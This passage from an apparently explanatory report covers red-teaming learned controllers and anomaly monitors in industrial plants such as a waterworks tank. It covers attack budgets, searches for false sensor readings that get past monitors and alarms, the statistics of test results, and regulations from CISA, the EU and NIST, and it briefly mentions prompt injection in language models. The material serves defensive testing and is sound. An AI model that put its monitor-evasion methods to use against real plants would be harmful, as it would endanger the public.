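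The limit on how far an attacker can change a reading, ε, should be stated in physical units such as centimetres, degrees or megawatts. Researchers often rescale every reading before they set ε, so the same value can allow physical changes of very different sizes. Suppose the standard deviation is 60 cm for a tank's level and 0.05 milligrams per litre for its chlorine. A limit of 0.075 standard deviations then allows an error of 4.5 cm in the level, which might matter, and less than 0.004 milligrams per litre in the chlorine, which is probably smaller than the sensor's ordinary error.

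The limit should depend on the attacker's access. Someone with a heater beside a thermometer may be able to add a few degrees, while someone who controls the messages can send any value in the instrument's range. If nobody knows the right limit, the tester can raise it until the plant fails. With the simple on-off rule and a constant error, the tank runs dry once the reading is more than 1 metre too high. It would overflow once the reading is more than 1 metre too low, but the float switch would prevent that.

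### Attacking the whole loop

The tester then searches for a series of false changes to the level reading, a(1), a(2), a(3) and so on, that

maximise the highest true water level, with every |a(t)| ≤ 50 cm and no alarm.

A second search looks for the lowest level instead. The controller, the monitor, the mass-balance check and the floats all run during both searches, so an attack that causes a loss has got past all of them. The result is the measure of hidden damage that Urbina and colleagues proposed.

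The tester has to search for new attacks after every change to the defences. If the tester finds an attack against the controller alone, then switches on the monitor and sees it catch that attack, the test shows little, because an attacker who knew about the monitor would have looked for a slower attack. Defences for image models repeatedly looked strong until someone searched for new attacks against them.

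Testers can find out which defences matter by switching them off one at a time and searching for attacks again each time. If the tank never overflows with the monitor off but does overflow with the float switch disconnected, the operator depends on the float switch and should inspect it regularly, even if the monitor has a high detection rate.

A search that finds no successful attack may be a poor search, and two checks can reveal this. First, raising the limit on the size of the change should never reduce the worst damage, because the attacker can still choose a smaller change. Second, an attacker with full knowledge of the system should do at least as well as one without it. The attacker trained on the two-part grid agent failed a check of this kind, because an attack transferred from another agent did more harm.

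Tekeste and colleagues recommend publishing the attack's settings, testing every defence against the same attack budget, and stating how many queries and how much computing a black-box attacker may use. They also recommend reporting ordinary performance alongside performance under attack. Otherwise, a controller that didn't use its sensor readings would look perfectly robust.

### From simulator to test bed

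In December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to begin with quick, simple tests on equipment meant for testing. Later tests should be more realistic and can include hardware in the loop, which usually means real control equipment connected to a simulated plant. Operators should move the system into the working plant for further tests only after they have tested it enough outside the plant.

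A simulator lets the tester try thousands of attacks. Real control hardware adds delays, rounding and lost messages, which can change the result. ROAM, the system that shuffles sensor labels, detected fewer attacks on a real-time simulator than in ordinary simulation. A physical test bed also has worn pumps and noisy sensors.

A test bed runs in real time, so 300 trials that each cover eight hours of operation take 100 days, even running around the clock. A fast simulator might finish them in an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to search for attacks in the simulator and repeat only the most harmful ones on the test bed. If one of them fails there, the tester should find out why before calling the plant safe, because the cause may be something an attacker could easily allow for, such as a half-second delay.

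In the working plant, the model can first run on live readings with its outputs disconnected. Even without an attack, this shows how often the model raises a false alarm or recommends something an operator would refuse.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a tester makes 300 attack attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt really had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of this result would be

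(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is just under 0.01. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This limit depends on the number of trials.

| Attempts, none successful | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to the attacks and conditions tested. Suppose an attack on the tank always works when the true level is above 3.6 metres, which happens 0.5% of the time. A tester who started 300 trials at random times would have a 22% chance of never starting one above that level. An attacker who knew about the weakness would wait for the level to rise that high and succeed every time. The trials also have to be independent, and repeating one attack 300 times from the same starting level is closer to one trial than to 300.

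Even a true success rate of 1% may not be low enough. If failed attempts raise no alarm, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

False alarms need a similar calculation. A monitor that checks the plant once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If 0.1% of these give a false alarm, the operators get

86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day,

or one about every 17 minutes. If the plant suffers one real attack a year, they will get more than 31,000 false alarms for each real attack. CISA and its partners ask operators to make this comparison between false alarms and the rate of real events. The number of separate interruptions may be lower in practice, because one faulty sensor can cause hundreds of false alarms in a row.

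To bring false alarms down to one a month, the monitor could raise only about one in every 2.6 million checks. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three months of normal operation without a false alarm, if false alarms occur independently. The normal SWaT records in the FEVA-ICS benchmark cover less than five days at one record a second. A monitor that raised no false alarms on them might still average one every day and a half.

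### Common mistakes in published tests

Many researchers test only on public data sets. Ghosh and colleagues list eight earlier attack methods for industrial monitors, four of them tested on SWaT. Using the same data makes results easier to compare, but those results all come from one small plant, and recordings can't show how the plant would react to an attack.

Some tests also alter recorded data in ways that no attacker could. A monitor that examines overlapping windows of four records receives most readings four times. If the tester alters each window separately, the level at 10:00:03 might be 2.00 metres in one window and 2.03 in the next, although the sensor sent only one value. Ghosh and colleagues say that earlier work often ignored this problem, and they require an altered reading to have the same value in every window that contains it.

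A poor choice of score can make a useless monitor look good. About 12% of the SWaT records come from attacks, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate. Some researchers instead use a score that credits a monitor with every record of an attack if it flags just one of them. If each attack lasted 300 records, a monitor that ignored the data and flagged 1% of records at random would get full credit for 95% of the attacks.

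| Score for random alarms | Each record counted separately | Whole attack credited after one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack records caught | 1% | 95% |
| Flagged records that are attacks | 12% | 93% |
| F1 score (combines the two) | 2% | 94% |

Counting one alarm as enough can be reasonable, since operators don't need 300 alarms about the same attack. But the test should then report how long the first alarm took and how many separate false alarms the operators received. At one record a second, the random monitor would produce 864 false alarms on a normal day.

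Testing a system by replaying recorded attacks is another mistake. In the simulated nuclear control room, the model that best resisted recorded messages did much worse against newly written ones.

Testers can also assume that the attacker has too much or too little access. Ghosh and colleagues criticise studies that assume full knowledge of a monitor's internals. Their objection is fair when the attack's success rate is used to estimate risk, but not when the attack is used to test a defence. The FEVA-ICS attacker can't alter commands to pumps, partly because this often requires taking over the PLC, but attackers in Poland and Minnesota did take over PLCs. A test for a badly protected plant should include both kinds of attacker.

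### The nine agencies' advice

Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and to make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. According to the summary in NSA (2025), operators should add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

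Returning to manual control may be difficult. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, the alternative to the learned controller is an operator adjusting two valves by hand, but the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. Operators at such a plant would have to keep practising manual control for the fallback to work.

The agencies also recommend a threshold for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the model's output no longer meets performance or safety requirements. This may not work if a false reading also hides the error it causes, so the threshold needs a measurement that the attacker hasn't falsified. The agencies suggest using alternative sensors when AI actively changes control logic.

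Their strongest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reason is that AI may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. They list prompt injection separately as a security risk. Better accuracy alone would not remove that risk, because a model that never made anything up could still follow an attacker's instructions.

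The agencies recommend regular red teaming (having a team act as attackers) and want operators to consider adversarial inputs and poisoned data. But they don't specify how much access the team should have, how large the false readings should be or what attack success rate is acceptable. An operator could run one weak attack on recorded data and plausibly claim to have followed the advice. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than operational technology (OT). Several companies that sell OT monitoring, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance and may benefit from its advice to install anomaly detection.

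### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law requiring evidence that a system is protected against adversarial inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. They must also document how the system complies, but makers of most infrastructure systems assess that compliance themselves.

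High-risk systems include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

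*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment that changed the dates, explains that technical standards were running late. The delay is a problem because a manufacturer can't easily show an "appropriate" level of robustness until there is an agreed way to measure it.

The amendment also changes which systems count as safety components. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, with no role in safety, does not count, but a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a vendor sells the town a learned pump controller to save electricity. The vendor could call this optimisation, while a regulator could reply that a failure might leave the town without water. A float switch might help the vendor's case, because it would reduce the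 harm from a controller failure.

Learned monitors may fall outside these duties. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. A monitor sold only to detect intruders might therefore not need evidence that it resists adversarial inputs, even though a similar model sold to detect dangerous water pressure would need it.

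Under the amendment, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. How much testing against false readings this involves will depend largely on the standards and on how strictly authorities apply them.

Cooley explains that if a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same type without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A waterworks could therefore buy a controller in 2029 that never had to meet Article 15. It may not always be clear whether retraining the controller's machine-learning model counts as a significant change.

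Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to AI in cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Lawmakers expect to add corresponding requirements to those laws later. A carmaker therefore can't rely on the December 2027 date to know when it will have to show that its lidar detector can withstand a laser attack.

### American and industrial standards

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks gives testers a shared vocabulary, including terms for evasion, poisoning and different levels of attacker knowledge, but it does not set a test that a plant has to pass. NIST's work on critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a profile that will apply NIST's voluntary framework for AI risks to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to emphasise adversarial robustness and rigorous testing, and one of the note's examples is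 a plant monitor hardened against adversarial input. The profile is also meant to help operators state their requirements to vendors, which would be useful if it led to test specifications in purchase contracts.

NIST has also drafted TEVV-Athlon, a general framework for evaluating AI systems. The public could comment on it until 6 October 2026, according to NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*.

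North America's bulk power system, which consists mainly of large generators and high-voltage lines, has binding security rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. They do not apply to waterworks. A commentator at Energy Central points out that nearly all of the standards predate AI, or at least generative AI, and neither allow nor forbid it. If a computer covered by the standards runs a learned model, the utility must protect the computer, for example by controlling who can log in, but it does not have to show how the model responds to a false reading.

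In March, US regulators approved 11 revised CIP standards so that operators could use virtualisation, which lets one physical computer run several separate software machines (Federal Register, 2026). ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026) describes a roadmap for keeping the CIP standards effective as the grid changes, so requirements for AI may come later.

Many industrial companies also follow IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of control systems. Its requirements include dividing a network into zones, controlling access and developing software securely, which make it harder for an attacker to reach the sensor readings. It also requires control systems to validate their inputs, but an ordinary validity check would accept a reading of 2.00 metres from a 4-metre tank whatever the true level was.
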